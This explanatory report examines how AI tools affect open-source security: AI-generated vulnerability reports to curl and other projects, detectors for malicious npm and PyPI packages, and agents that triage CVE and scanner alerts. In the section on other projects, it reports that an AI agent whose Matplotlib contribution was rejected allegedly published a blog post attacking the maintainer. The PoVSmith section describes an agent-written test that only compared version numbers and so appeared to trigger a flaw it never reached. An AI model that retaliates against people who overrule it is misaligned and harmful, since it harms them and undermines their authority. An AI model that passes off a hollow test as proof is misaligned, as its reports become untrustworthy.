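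To check a report, the maintainer has to know who controls the input, what the documentation promises and how real applications call the code. The Mythos scan in May went wrong partly because it reported three shortcomings that curl's documentation describes. The model may never have opened those pages, since the scan's line count covered only the two directories that hold curl's program code.

It is harder to look up how code is used in practice. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains of reports in which an AI model has combined curl's many options in a sequence that no application is likely to use. In other reports the fault appears every time, so any developer whose program triggered it would notice at once and change the program. The bugs are real in both cases, but fixing them protects hardly anyone. This helps explain why curl's 11% is far below the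 true positive rate of Anthropic's wider programme, which counts "won't fix" bugs as true positives.

Experienced people also find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. In Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of April 18, 2026, a report was first counted as the seventh confirmed vulnerability awaiting release and then, on reflection, reclassified as just a bug. Stenberg acknowledges that human reporters often get this wrong too.

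Maintainers can write some of this knowledge down. *not a security issue* (2026) recommends that projects publish a list of problems they do not regard as vulnerabilities, with a reason for each, and credits such a list with making the curl scan useful. It also recommends adding a short threat model below the list that states who the attacker is, what the attacker controls and what the project is trying to protect. An agent can read both before filing a report, but a written list will still not show which combinations of options people actually use.

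Reporters can also separate vulnerabilities from other problems before they send anything. In September AISLE gave curl a list of 160 further problems that it said were not vulnerabilities. Most were genuine, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of September 25, 2026, and the maintainers picked the ones they wanted to fix, in any order and with no deadline. If AISLE had sent the same 160 as security reports, the maintainers would have had to assess each one. AISLE has more CVEs in curl than any other group or person. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) praises its findings as detailed and accurate, and also credits the skilled people behind them.

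### OpenSSL, OpenSC and other projects

AISLE's reports also proved accurate at OpenSSL, a cryptography library that much of the internet relies on. In January 2026 the OpenSSL team published fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE's system had found, according to The Next Web. According to *AISLE Discovered 12 out of 12 OpenSSL Vulnerabilities*, a summary of the company's account, the team directly adopted AISLE's proposed fixes for five of the 12, and AISLE found six more flaws in new code before the code was released.

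The twelve-out-of-twelve figure shows that maintainers of a heavily studied library accepted a dozen findings from an AI system as real vulnerabilities. It doesn't measure precision, because it leaves out any reports the maintainers rejected, or recall, because it leaves out any flaws that nobody had found.

The record at OpenSC, a project for using smart cards, is less clear. In February, Anthropic said its model had found more than 500 vulnerabilities and gave a flaw in OpenSC as one of three examples. The maintainers changed the code, but their note on the change called the function a magnet for analysis tools and CVEs. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, took this to mean that they considered the change pointless and made it only to stop the reports. This is one mailing-list member's guess about the maintainers' motives, but it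 is a reason not to count every patch as agreement that a vulnerability existed.

Invented or careless reports have caused problems for many projects besides curl. Axios found that some projects have closed their bounty programmes and others ban people who submit bad AI-generated reports. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, told Axios that many people who submit reports now don't know enough to answer a maintainer's follow-up questions. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, rejected a contribution because the project did not accept work from AI agents. The agent allegedly responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh, and apologised the next day.

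### The time each report takes

Robinson said each report takes two to eight hours of unbudgeted work. He estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, but that some projects now get hundreds at once.

curl went from three or four reports a week in September 2025 to more than one a day in May 2026. In October about ten a day arrived for several days in a row, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of October 24, 2026. By Robinson's figures, ten reports would take between 20 and 80 hours, so seven maintainers, most of them volunteers, could not keep up with that pace for long. In May Stenberg was spending almost every working day on security reports and was worried about the health of the rest of the team.

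Better reports have not reduced maintainers' work. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function by searching for the function, but an accurate report hundreds of lines long takes hours to days, because somebody has to understand the bug and decide whether an attacker could exploit it. The fix itself is usually quick, but if the bug is a vulnerability, the team also has to work out which versions contain it and write a public advisory.

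Checking an AI tool's findings can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells software security tools, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

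Since October 26, curl has asked people to report suspected flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. Only reports of flaws that might be high or critical stay private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a minor flaw before users have the fix, and that each report still takes as much work. The project can't ignore minor flaws, because if it refuses to issue a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue it.

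The maintainers have also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, partly because of poor AI-assisted submissions. They stop assessing reports for a few days before releases.

Other organisations have responded with advice, new procedures and money. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) advises maintainers on writing security policies and threat models that can handle AI-assisted reports. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, runs its own scans and lets each project decide what a finding means. According to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, the reports rank findings by how much they matter in real deployments, so a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches can wait. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that in March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced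 $12.5 million in grants from seven AI and technology companies to help maintainers assess incoming reports and fix the flaws.

OSS Scanner's second batch for curl, 25 findings all rated Low, arrived in the first week of December. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of December 5, 2026, the maintainers already had 19 CVEs to publish with a release the following Wednesday and postponed the batch until after that release. Stenberg had written in November that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

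## Detecting malicious packages in public registries

A malicious package is written to do harm, whereas a vulnerability is usually a mistake, so anyone who checks a new package, or a new version of an old one, has to judge what its author intended. Suppose that version 2.2 of the date library runs a system command during installation and contacts a server. It might be fetching time-zone data or sending the developer's passwords to a thief, and the code for the two can look almost the same.

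*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what code can do (capability) and what it is for (intent). In the paper's collection of 6,420 malicious npm package versions, 72% abused the scripts that npm runs automatically during installation. Well-known build tools also use such scripts for harmless purposes.

Databricks, a data and AI company, studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Hijacked legitimate packages made up 7% of them but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. A detector that caught every purpose-made package but missed every hijacked one would have had 93% recall on that collection and prevented almost none of the exposure. In this section's recall figures, each package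 counts once, however many people downloaded it.

Registries miss some malicious packages. npm does some malware scanning, but a known worm got past it in four package releases in September 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). Another group of attackers has published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023, with 40,000 downloads in total (Arghire, 2026, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*).

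### What each kind of detector examines

GuardDog, an open-source rule-based scanner, searches a package's code and description for suspicious patterns. It also checks whether sensitive data, such as the name of the user's computer, flows to a network connection, and it has a list of installation scripts known to be harmless. Other tools run the package in a sandbox and record what it does.

Machine-learning detectors learn from packages that people have labelled. They turn each package into numbers, such as how many files of each type it has or how often it calls certain functions, and look for combinations typical of malware. They can become outdated quickly. One version of a detector called SAP caught 87% of the malware from 2021 in Guo and colleagues' collection but 39% of the malware from 2023. Attackers had started writing shorter, plainer code that looked more like ordinary code.

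Detectors based on language models read the code itself. SocketAI has a model write a report on the package, criticise it, and then write a final version. IntelGuard searches a knowledge base, built from more than 8,000 reports on past attacks, for malware that resembles the code. It then prompts a model to compare the two and judge whether the code's behaviour fits the package's stated purpose.

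SocketAI and IntelGuard run every package through the same stages. An agent can instead choose its next step, which helps when the harmful part of a package is encoded or hosted on a remote server.

### How CHASE investigates a package

*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes an agent system for PyPI with a supervisor that plans the investigation and two workers. One worker decodes hidden text and can run fragments of code in a sandbox. The other looks up web addresses, downloads files and searches for reports of past attacks. All three use openly available models small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

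Toda and Mori show how the system examined libstrreplacecpu, a package advertised as a tool for building text interfaces. The package's installation file contained an encoded command for Windows.

1. The supervisor read the source code and drafted a plan.
2. It asked the decoding worker to decode the command.
3. The worker returned the decoded command, which contained a Dropbox address.
4. The supervisor added the address to its plan and dropped a further analysis of the command, which it no longer needed.
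5. It asked the web worker about the address. Seven security vendors had flagged it as malicious in the past.
6. It asked the web worker about the author's email address and another suspicious address in the code.
7. It decided that it had enough information and wrote a report.

The supervisor could not have planned the fifth step in detail at the start, because the address only appeared in the third.

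Toda and Mori tested CHASE on 500 malicious packages and 2,500 harmless ones, which they picked at random from new PyPI uploads. On the first run it caught 492 of the malicious packages (98.4%) and ran out of time on the other eight. It raised two false alarms among the 2,475 harmless packages it finished. In both cases it mistook something insecure for something malicious. The median package took four and a half minutes.

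CHASE's recall in practice is probably lower than the reported figure. The malicious packages came from a public collection of known malware, and one of CHASE's workers searches the web. In the example above, seven vendors had already flagged the address, but on the day of a new attack there may be no reports to find. CHASE also reads only a package's installation file, its main file and whatever the main file imports, and Toda and Mori tested only packages that had both an installation file and a main file.

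Three security professionals assessed CHASE's reports on one harmless and two malicious packages. They generally found the reports clear, but the one on the harmless package was full of warnings about theoretical risks. Someone reading many such reports could easily mistake such a warning for a finding that the package is malicious.

### Eleven detectors on the same npm packages

Developers usually test their detectors on their own data, so their published scores are hard to compare. Guo and colleagues ran 11 npm detectors on one set of packages. They gathered malicious versions from academic collections and from mirror sites that still held packages npm had removed. Three experts reviewed 7,787 of these and discarded 1,367 (18%) because fewer than two experts judged them malicious. Existing malware collections therefore contain many errors, which affect the detectors trained or tested on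 them.

The researchers used 7,288 of npm's most downloaded packages as the harmless samples in the test. The table gives results for five of the detectors. Its last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Detector | Main method | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj (static version) | Flags any sensitive function | 50.4% | 98.7% | 86% |
| GuardDog | Rules and data tracing | 97.0% | 89.9% | 2.5% |
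| SAP (decision tree) | Machine learning | 99.9% | 65.6% | 0.07% |
| SocketAI | Language model that criticises its own report | 98.2% | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with examples of known malware | 98.2% | 93.8% | 1.5% |

IntelGuard did best overall, and SocketAI missed more than half of the malware, although both used GPT-4.1 mini. Guo and colleagues found three reasons for SocketAI's misses. Its second stage tells the model to challenge its earlier findings of malicious code, and the model often reversed correct ones. The model also tended to score real malware just below the alarm threshold. Finally, SocketAI reads at most 20 files per package, which left some of the harmful code unexamined.

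The researchers attribute the whole 49-point gap to how the two systems present evidence to the model. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the examples of known malware caused the gap, because a lower threshold or a higher file limit might have closed part of it. SocketAI's code is not public, so the researchers rebuilt it from its published description, and they warn that the commercial service may do better.

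GuardDog uses no language model, yet it found twice as much malware as SocketAI and came within four points of IntelGuard. It took about 2.5 seconds per package, while SocketAI took 146. Using a language model is not enough by itself to beat a well-maintained set of rules. But the test used GPT-4.1 mini, which was a small model even when it came out in 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the same designs would perform with a current model.

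IntelGuard's developers reported a false-positive rate of 0.5% on 4,087 packages in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026). The larger test found a rate three times as high. Both papers' acknowledgements list the same Singaporean research programmes, so the larger test may not be fully independent of IntelGuard's developers.

### Verdicts, explanations and repeated runs

An analyst who receives an alarm about a package wants to know what it does, partly because the response depends on whether it stole passwords or installed a cryptocurrency miner. *Mind the Gap* (Ryan, Erfan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 language models could detect malicious Python packages and identify what they do. The models answered prompts and had no access to tools.

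The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and is low if either one is low. With the best settings, the models averaged 0.91 for classifying packages as malicious or not, 0.75 for identifying the general type of behaviour, such as sending data out, and 0.52 for selecting the specific behaviours from a list of 47.

Many errors came from reading code too superficially. For example, a model would report that a program was fetching malware when it was downloading a harmless file. Only 0.3% of the answers listed exactly the right behaviours, while 74% mixed correct ones with false ones and left others out. The test also accounts for some of the errors. Several of its 47 labels are similar, and in at least one case the model's answer was more accurate than the official label, which described code that the attacker had disabled.

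The yes-or-no results rest on only 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.99, but missing a single malicious package lowers recall by ten percentage points. In about half of the combinations of model, prompt and settings, more than half of the alarms were false.

Scores also depended heavily on the model's settings. With one style of prompt, Qwen3 Coder scored 0 at the lowest temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are) and a perfect 1 at the highest. A published score therefore means little without the exact prompt and settings used.

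Ryan and colleagues repeated the behaviour-naming task up to five times per package with the same settings, and found the labels somewhat more consistent at low temperatures. But they asked for each yes-or-no verdict only once per setting, so they did not measure how often an identical second run would change the verdict from malicious to harmless.

CHASE offers a little more evidence. It timed out on 33 packages in the first run, on six of those in a second, and on none in a third, and it eventually classified all 33 correctly. The code had not changed between runs, but the supervisor had sometimes started needlessly detailed investigations, such as checking every dependency for vulnerabilities. Retrying solves that problem, but Toda and Mori did not rerun the packages that CHASE had finished, so nobody knows how many of those verdicts would have changed.

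The closest measurement with newer models comes from a related task, finding vulnerabilities in AI-written code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran 26 prompts ten times each through a detection system, using several Claude models. On average, 81% of the runs for a prompt reached its most common verdict, and all ten runs agreed for only about eight prompts. Some of this variation may come from differences in the code, if the models wrote it anew for each run. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a single verdict on a package would hold if the check were repeated.

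### False alarms on an ordinary day

In Guo and colleagues' test, 47% of the packages were malicious. In a real registry almost none are, so the same detector would have much lower precision there.

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, collected 91,949 package releases from PyPI over 37 days in the spring of 2025, about 2,485 a day. They counted 216 malicious ones, about 5.8 a day. This base rate of roughly one in 425 is a minimum, because malicious releases that nobody has noticed count as harmless.

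Suppose IntelGuard had checked all of these releases. In the npm test it raised 108 false alarms on 7,288 harmless packages, which is a false-positive rate of 1.48%. If that rate and its recall of 93.8% carried over to PyPI, an average day would look like this:

- Malicious releases caught: 0.938 × 5.8 = about 5.5
- False alarms: 0.0148 × 2,479 = about 37
- Precision: 5.5 / (5.5 + 37) = about 13%

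So almost nine out of ten alarms from a detector with 98% precision in the test would be false. With 2.5 malicious releases a day instead of 5.8, precision would fall to about 6%. Precision would rise during a large attack, such as the one in August 2026 that put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours (Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*).

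The assumption that the rates carry over is weak. Guo and colleagues chose popular packages partly because these tend to set off more false alarms, so the false-positive rate on ordinary uploads could be lower. GuardDog, however, had a false-positive rate of 2.5% on popular npm packages and 8.2% on the new PyPI packages that Toda and Mori used, although its rules for the two languages differ. Recall can also drop. Montaruli and colleagues' own detector found about 95% of the malware in a standard collection, but a version trained on that collection found only 69% on live PyPI at the same nominal false-positive rate. Attackers also adapt. Amazon has said that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like and that attackers are starting to probe AI-based code systems, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*.

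The calculation agrees fairly well with field results. Montaruli and colleagues' detector uses XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, rather than an LLM agent. Its operators can adjust its sensitivity. At a setting meant to give 1% false positives, it found 180 of the 216 malicious releases and raised 781 false alarms, for a precision of 19%. At the 0.1% setting, it found 92 and raised 81 false alarms, or 2.5 correct alarms and 2.2 false ones a day.

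The stricter setting raised precision to 53%, but the detector then missed 57% of the malware. This may be the best trade-off that a registry's staff can handle. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the false alarms, and its maintainers have said they can spare about 20 minutes a week for this work. At a minute per alert, IntelGuard's projected alarms would take nearly five hours a week. The XGBoost detector's would take about half an hour, including 15 minutes for false alarms.

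*LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) describes a system that uses an LLM and scanned over 20,000 new packages on live PyPI in four months. Its developers sent 32 reports to PyPI, which confirmed 19 (59%). The other 13 mostly concerned packages that contact outside servers, as much legitimate software does. The developers do not say how much malware the system missed.

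The same arithmetic applies to newer registries, such as those for agent "skills", add-ons that combine written instructions with code and that developers share much as they share packages. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector for malicious skills. It reached 80% precision and 95% recall on a test set of 234 skills, half of them malicious, which implies that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. The researchers then collected 66,157 skills from a public registry and confirmed 627 as malicious, about 1%. At the test's false-positive rate, the detector would have raised more than 15,000 false alarms, and the researchers needed additional testing and manual review to find the malicious skills.

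### Agents as a second stage

CHASE's two false alarms came from 2,475 new packages, about one day's uploads to PyPI. If that rate were typical, CHASE would catch nearly all of the 5.8 malicious releases a day and raise two false alarms, for a precision of about 74%. But an estimate based on only two false alarms is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from one every four days to seven a day.

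Toda and Mori propose using a fast scanner to clear most packages, using CHASE to investigate only the suspicious ones, and leaving the final decision to a person. Guo and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for npm, running GuardDog first and a language model second.

They also measured how often GuardDog and IntelGuard agreed, which makes it possible to estimate what the second stage would do there. IntelGuard is not an agent, but nobody seems to have published the same test with one. GuardDog alone raised about 180 false alarms. Requiring IntelGuard to agree cut these to 29, while recall fell from 89.9% to 86.3%. At PyPI's base rate, and with the same assumption as before, that would mean about five correct alarms and ten false ones a day.

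This is a large improvement, but smaller than one would expect from the two false-positive rates. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 1.5% of all harmless packages, but 16% of those that GuardDog had already wrongly flagged. A harmless package that one detector flags is more likely to be flagged by another. CHASE's false-positive rate of two in 2,475 comes from ordinary packages, so it would probably also be higher on packages that a scanner had already flagged.

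An agent could also make it practical to run the first stage at a more sensitive setting. At a 10% false-positive rate, the XGBoost detector found 91% of the malicious releases, more than twice as many as at the strict setting, but it raised about 250 false alarms a day, too many for people to review. CHASE, which handles ten packages at once, could check them in about two hours on one server. If it wrongly confirmed as small a share of them as in its own test, less than one false alarm a day would reach a person. If it did as badly as IntelGuard did with GuardDog's alarms, about 40 would. The value of adding an agent depends on where it falls in that range, and measuring this requires a trial on packages that a first stage has already flagged.

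The agent reviews only the packages that the scanner flags, so it can't catch malware the scanner misses, and it may wrongly dismiss some that the scanner catches. SocketAI shows how easily a model can do this when its instructions push it to doubt its suspicions. A registry could at least estimate how many packages the agent wrongly dismisses by having people recheck a sample of its dismissals.

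A company has a much easier job than a registry because it only needs to check the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues worked with a multinational whose products relied on 584 Python packages, which had 1,596 releases over the 37 days, or about 43 a day. Even at the sensitive setting, the XGBoost detector raised only 46 false alarms. None of the releases was malicious, so the trial could not measure recall. With so few releases, the company could skip the first stage and have an agent read all of them. At CHASE's speed, reading them one at a time would take a little over three hours a day.

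## Judging whether a known vulnerability or scanner alert matters

Rule-based scanners flag every component version that matches a CVE and all code that matches one of their patterns, so someone has to decide which alerts apply to the product. When Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) built *VEX-Bench*, a collection of real cases for testing agents, experienced annotators took about half an hour per case to decide whether a CVE in a dependency applied.

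### Reachability

A flaw in a dependency is reachable if the product's own code can make the flawed code run. Suppose the CVE for version 2.1 of the date library concerns one function, which turns typed text into a date and hangs on some inputs. A scanner finds version 2.1 listed for five products and raises the same alert for each.

| Product | What the investigation finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
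| Web shop | The checkout page passes whatever a visitor types to the flawed function | Affected |
| Payroll system | The SBOM is out of date, and the product no longer contains the library | Not affected: code not present |
| Staff calendar | It uses the library only to print dates and never calls the flawed function | Not affected: code not reachable |
| Booking site | It calls the function only if an administrator turns on typed dates, which are off by default | Not affected: requires configuration |
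| Photo archive | The function hangs only on Windows, and the archive runs on Linux | Not affected: requires environment |

The four reasons are the ones in VEX-Bench, which adapted them from a list by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

A reachable flaw can still be harmless, for example if the web shop passes the function only dates that its own server produced.

Some scanners already trace which functions a program calls. Shi and colleagues tried this on their 30 cases in the programming language Go. The product was affected in 7 of them. With version matching alone, Google's OSV-Scanner raised 29 alarms, including all 7 correct ones. With call tracing turned on, it raised 21, of which 6 were correct. Tracing identifies possible calls, but a call may depend on conditions that never occur when the program runs. Checking this requires a person or an LLM agent to read the code.

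### An agent for container images

A container image packs an application with everything it needs to run, so a scan of one image can match many CVEs. *LLM agents for vulnerability identification and verification of CVEs* (ZeMicheal, Chen and colleagues, October 2024) presents an early agent that NVIDIA researchers built to sort these matches in five steps.

1. A scanner lists the CVEs that seem to match the image.
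2. A language model turns each CVE's description, plus recent threat reports, into a checklist.
3. An agent works through the checklist. It can look up packages in the SBOM, search the source code and documentation, search the web and compare version numbers.
4. Another call to a model condenses the answers into a paragraph.
5. A last call assigns a label, either "vulnerable" or one of ten reasons why the flaw is not exploitable.

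One example concerns an overflow in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The checklist asked which version the image contained, whether the application copied data without checking its size, whether it handled untrusted input, and what other protections it had. The agent found version 1.22.2 in the SBOM and concluded that the image was not vulnerable, because the affected versions were those before 1.19. It compared the versions with a tool that the researchers had added because the models struggled to work out that version 1.9.1 comes before 1.10.

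The system was tested on two sets of CVEs. The first had 45 cases, created by altering package versions and scanner reports, and some were false matches. Larger models did much better on this set than the smallest, Llama 3 8B, which often failed to use the comparison tool. The second set had 35 CVEs that analysts had investigated in a real image. In 75.7% of cases, the system agreed with the analysts on whether the flaw was exploitable, and in 54.0% it agreed on the exact label.

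ZeMicheal and colleagues highlight the system's 92.9% precision for "vulnerable" verdicts but do not give its recall. Eight or nine of the system's verdicts were wrong. With so few cases, 92.9% precision means that only one or two of these errors were false "vulnerable" verdicts, so at least six must have been flaws that the analysts considered exploitable and the system dismissed.

The analysts often disagreed among themselves too, so some of the gap may reflect differences in judgement more than error. The models are also more than two years old.

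### Seventy-five cases from real projects

In VEX-Bench, a more recent benchmark, each case consists of a complete open-source project and the CVE number of a vulnerability in one of its dependencies. The agent has to find out for itself what the vulnerability is, locate the relevant code among a median of 273,000 lines, and decide whether the project is affected, giving a reason. The project was affected in 22 cases and not affected in 53.

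The counts below are calculated from the published rates and rounded. The agents' figures are averages over three runs.

| System | Affected cases found (of 22) | Wrong "affected" verdicts (of 53) | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner (version matching) | 17 | 45 | not given |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 | 5 | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 2 | $1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 | 6 | $0.60 |

All three agents removed most of the scanner's false alarms, but only Claude Opus 4.6 also found more of the affected cases than the scanner did. The cheapest model in the test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, missed 13 of the 22 affected cases. Some of the misses may be runs that timed out or ended in an answer such as "uncertain", which the researchers scored as failures.

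Agents were less reliable about the reason for a verdict than about the verdict itself. GPT-5.5 did best on reasons, choosing the right category in 78% of cases, compared with 89% for the verdict alone. Some of its errors are debatable. It often wrote "requires configuration" where the label was "code not reachable", and the researchers found that both explanations fitted four of the five such cases they reviewed. The difference can still matter, because the company has to recheck a verdict that depends on a setting if that setting changes.

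Some of the labels may also be wrong. When a second annotator reviewed each case, only 88% of the initial labels stood without revision, so a single expert's judgment isn't fully reliable either. The benchmark also excludes JavaScript, and its cases come from popular projects whose developers had proposed a dependency change that mentioned the CVE. Alerts that nobody acted on may differ from these. The agents saw only the code and its default settings, so the results don't show how well they would judge a product as a particular company runs it.

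### SBOMs and VEX statements written by models

If an SBOM omits a component, no alert about that component ever appears, and there is nothing for an agent to judge.

Few studies have measured the quality of SBOMs written by language models. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that uses a model to write part of the bill of materials for an AI system. In preliminary results on eight projects, the tool was highly accurate on structured fields but did less well on free text. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) compares ordinary SBOM generators with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model used to extract the dependencies of agent skills. Ordinary generators can't list the other skills and online services that a skill relies on, so a model has an obvious use there. Neither study measures how often a model would omit a component from the SBOM of an application such as a web shop.

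VEX-Bench measures the verdict and the reason, which are the core of a VEX statement. But nobody seems to have published a study of how many VEX statements issued by agents for products in use turned out to be wrong.

### Tests that trigger the flaw

Developers often want to see a flaw triggered from their own application before they treat an alert as urgent. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (Kanchi, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes PoVSmith, a system that writes tests that do this for Java applications.

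PoVSmith uses OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, to search the application for public methods that lead to the flawed library function. Codex also receives a test from the library's developers that demonstrates the flaw. It then writes, runs and revises a similar test that reaches the function through the application. A separate script runs the finished test, and another model, GPT-5.1, reads the test and the log to judge whether the test triggered the flaw.

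The researchers tested PoVSmith on 33 applications, each with a vulnerable library. It found 152 valid ways to reach the flawed functions and wrote a test for each. The researchers inspected the tests themselves and judged that 84 (55%) triggered the flaw. On a sample of one test per application, PoVSmith succeeded 23 times and an earlier LLM-based tool succeeded 5 times.

In one failure that looks convincing at first, a test meant to trigger a flaw in the fastjson library only checked whether the version number was below the first fixed one and, if so, reported an error. The scanner had already made the same version comparison.

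GPT-5.1 was not much help in identifying such failures. It accepted 103 tests, of which 69 (67%) were good, and rejected 49, of which 15 were good. Since 55% of all the tests were good, the share of good tests was only 12 percentage points higher among those it accepted. It reported "high" confidence in every judgement, so a reader could not use its confidence to decide which to recheck.

A working test is strong evidence that the application can trigger the flaw. But the test calls a method inside the application directly, so someone still has to establish whether an outsider's input can reach that method. A failed test is much weaker evidence that the application is safe. In 37 cases the test ran and the program behaved safely, perhaps because the application had its own protection, but other tests failed because the agent set up the data wrongly or never used the harmful input. Success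 also varied with the type of flaw. PoVSmith succeeded in only 3 of 30 tests for flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely. These flaws are among the most dangerous, so the lack of a working test is a poor reason to dismiss one.

### Alerts about code and build pipelines

Rule-based scanners also flag code that has no CVE. The GitHub Security Lab, which looks for flaws in open-source software, regularly runs the scanner CodeQL on selected projects. In January 2026, GitHub's *AI-supported vulnerability triage with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent* described how the lab uses a language model to sort the alerts, many of which concern build pipelines.

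A typical alert warns that a pipeline with access to the project's secrets might run a stranger's code. The alert is false if the pipeline has no secrets or special permissions, if the maintainers have turned the pipeline off, or if an earlier step lets only maintainers start it. Such restrictions take many forms, so they are hard to describe in a rule but fairly easy to recognise when reading.

The team therefore split the work into small tasks. The model records what starts the pipeline, which permissions and secrets it has, and which other pipelines call it, citing a file and line number for each fact. It then checks these notes against the usual reasons for a false alarm. If none applies, the model writes a report, and a person verifies it. The model sometimes missed some of the events that start a pipeline, so the team gave that job to an ordinary program, much as NVIDIA did with version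 numbers.

This led to the discovery of about 30 real vulnerabilities in a few months, mostly with Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was already an old model. GitHub does not say how many alerts the system examined or how many real ones it dismissed, so these results show that the method can work but do not measure its precision or recall.

GitHub's second post, *How to scan for vulnerabilities with GitHub Security Lab's open source AI-powered framework*, published in March, attributes a large share of false alarms to scanning without regard to what the software is for. For example, some services in build pipelines exist to run arbitrary code in a sandbox, so an alert that they run arbitrary code is true but matters only if the code can escape. The team now has the model describe each component's purpose and users before it looks for flaws, and had reported more than 80 vulnerabilities this way by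 the time of the post. The team recommends repeating the search because a second run sometimes gives entirely different results.

QRS, a system by Tsigkourakos and Patsakis (2026), looks for vulnerabilities itself instead of starting from a scanner's alerts. One agent writes new CodeQL rules for the package, another examines the matches, and a third reviews the evidence afresh and gives a verdict. In a test on 20 known flaws in Python packages, four combinations of models together found 19, and the best single combination found 16. Running QRS on the 100 most downloaded PyPI packages led to five new CVEs.

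In that second trial, the last agent sorted its candidates with 22% to 49% precision, depending on the models. With one pair of Claude models, the published rates imply that 50 of 954 candidates were genuine. The agent kept 104, including 46 of the genuine ones, and dismissed 850, including the other 4. A person who read only the 104 would have seen nearly all the real problems after reading less than an eighth of the candidates.

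An alert can also be correct under its rule and still not matter. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala used two language models to look for security problems in 4,022 code changes from coding agents. The models flagged at least one problem in 39% of the changes, most often an instruction to download a component without specifying its exact version. They also flagged 294 passwords, keys and other secrets written into the code. The study labels 272 as valid, but only 74 were genuine, live credentials.

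So 93% of the flagged secrets passed as valid, but only 25% could have let somebody in. The study's precision of 91%, measured against human labels on a sample of changes, describes how well the models recognised problems of the kinds they were told to look for, not how often an alert required action. Reviewers and security bots, meanwhile, had raised a warning about only 14 of the 74 live secrets. (People had written about two thirds of them, even though coding agents had produced most of the surrounding work.)

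### The unequal cost of the two errors

Wrongly marking a product "affected" wastes perhaps half an hour of someone's time, but wrongly marking it "not affected" may leave it vulnerable until an attacker finds the flaw, because people seldom reopen cases closed this way.

An agent needs more evidence to dismiss a flaw than to confirm it, because a single input that triggers the flaw is enough to confirm it, while dismissing it requires showing that no input can. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model makes that decision on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were real bugs. GPT-5.5 wrongly dismissed between 11 and 18 of the 40, depending on the system it was part of.

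Their own system, EVIDENT, instead has the model write a small program that isolates the suspicious code. A conventional analysis tool then checks whether the error can occur there for any input, and EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the tool rules the error out. With GPT-5.5, it dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 real bugs. It might still miss other bugs, since a system that misses 7% of bugs would have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 40. The small program might also leave out the input that triggers the error, which EVIDENT checks for but cannot rule out.

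Even so, the systems that let GPT-5.5 decide were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall than EVIDENT. Four fifths of the warnings were false, so a system could gain more accuracy by dismissing false alarms than it lost by dismissing bugs. A company that chose its tool by accuracy would have picked one that dismissed more than a quarter of the bugs.

Xiong and Zhang (*Sifting the Noise*, 2026) found a similar trade-off with small Java test programs. Scanners flagged over 92% of the harmless programs, and the best agent reduced that to 6.3%. But they warn that aggressively removing false alarms can also lead an agent to dismiss real vulnerabilities.

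In VEX-Bench, GPT-5.5 made eight errors and Claude Opus 4.6 made nine. Six of GPT-5.5's errors were missed vulnerabilities, compared with three of Opus's. Opus raised four more false alarms, which would take an engineer about two hours to clear up. Finding three more real vulnerabilities is well worth that time, so Opus would be the better choice for most companies despite its slightly lower accuracy.

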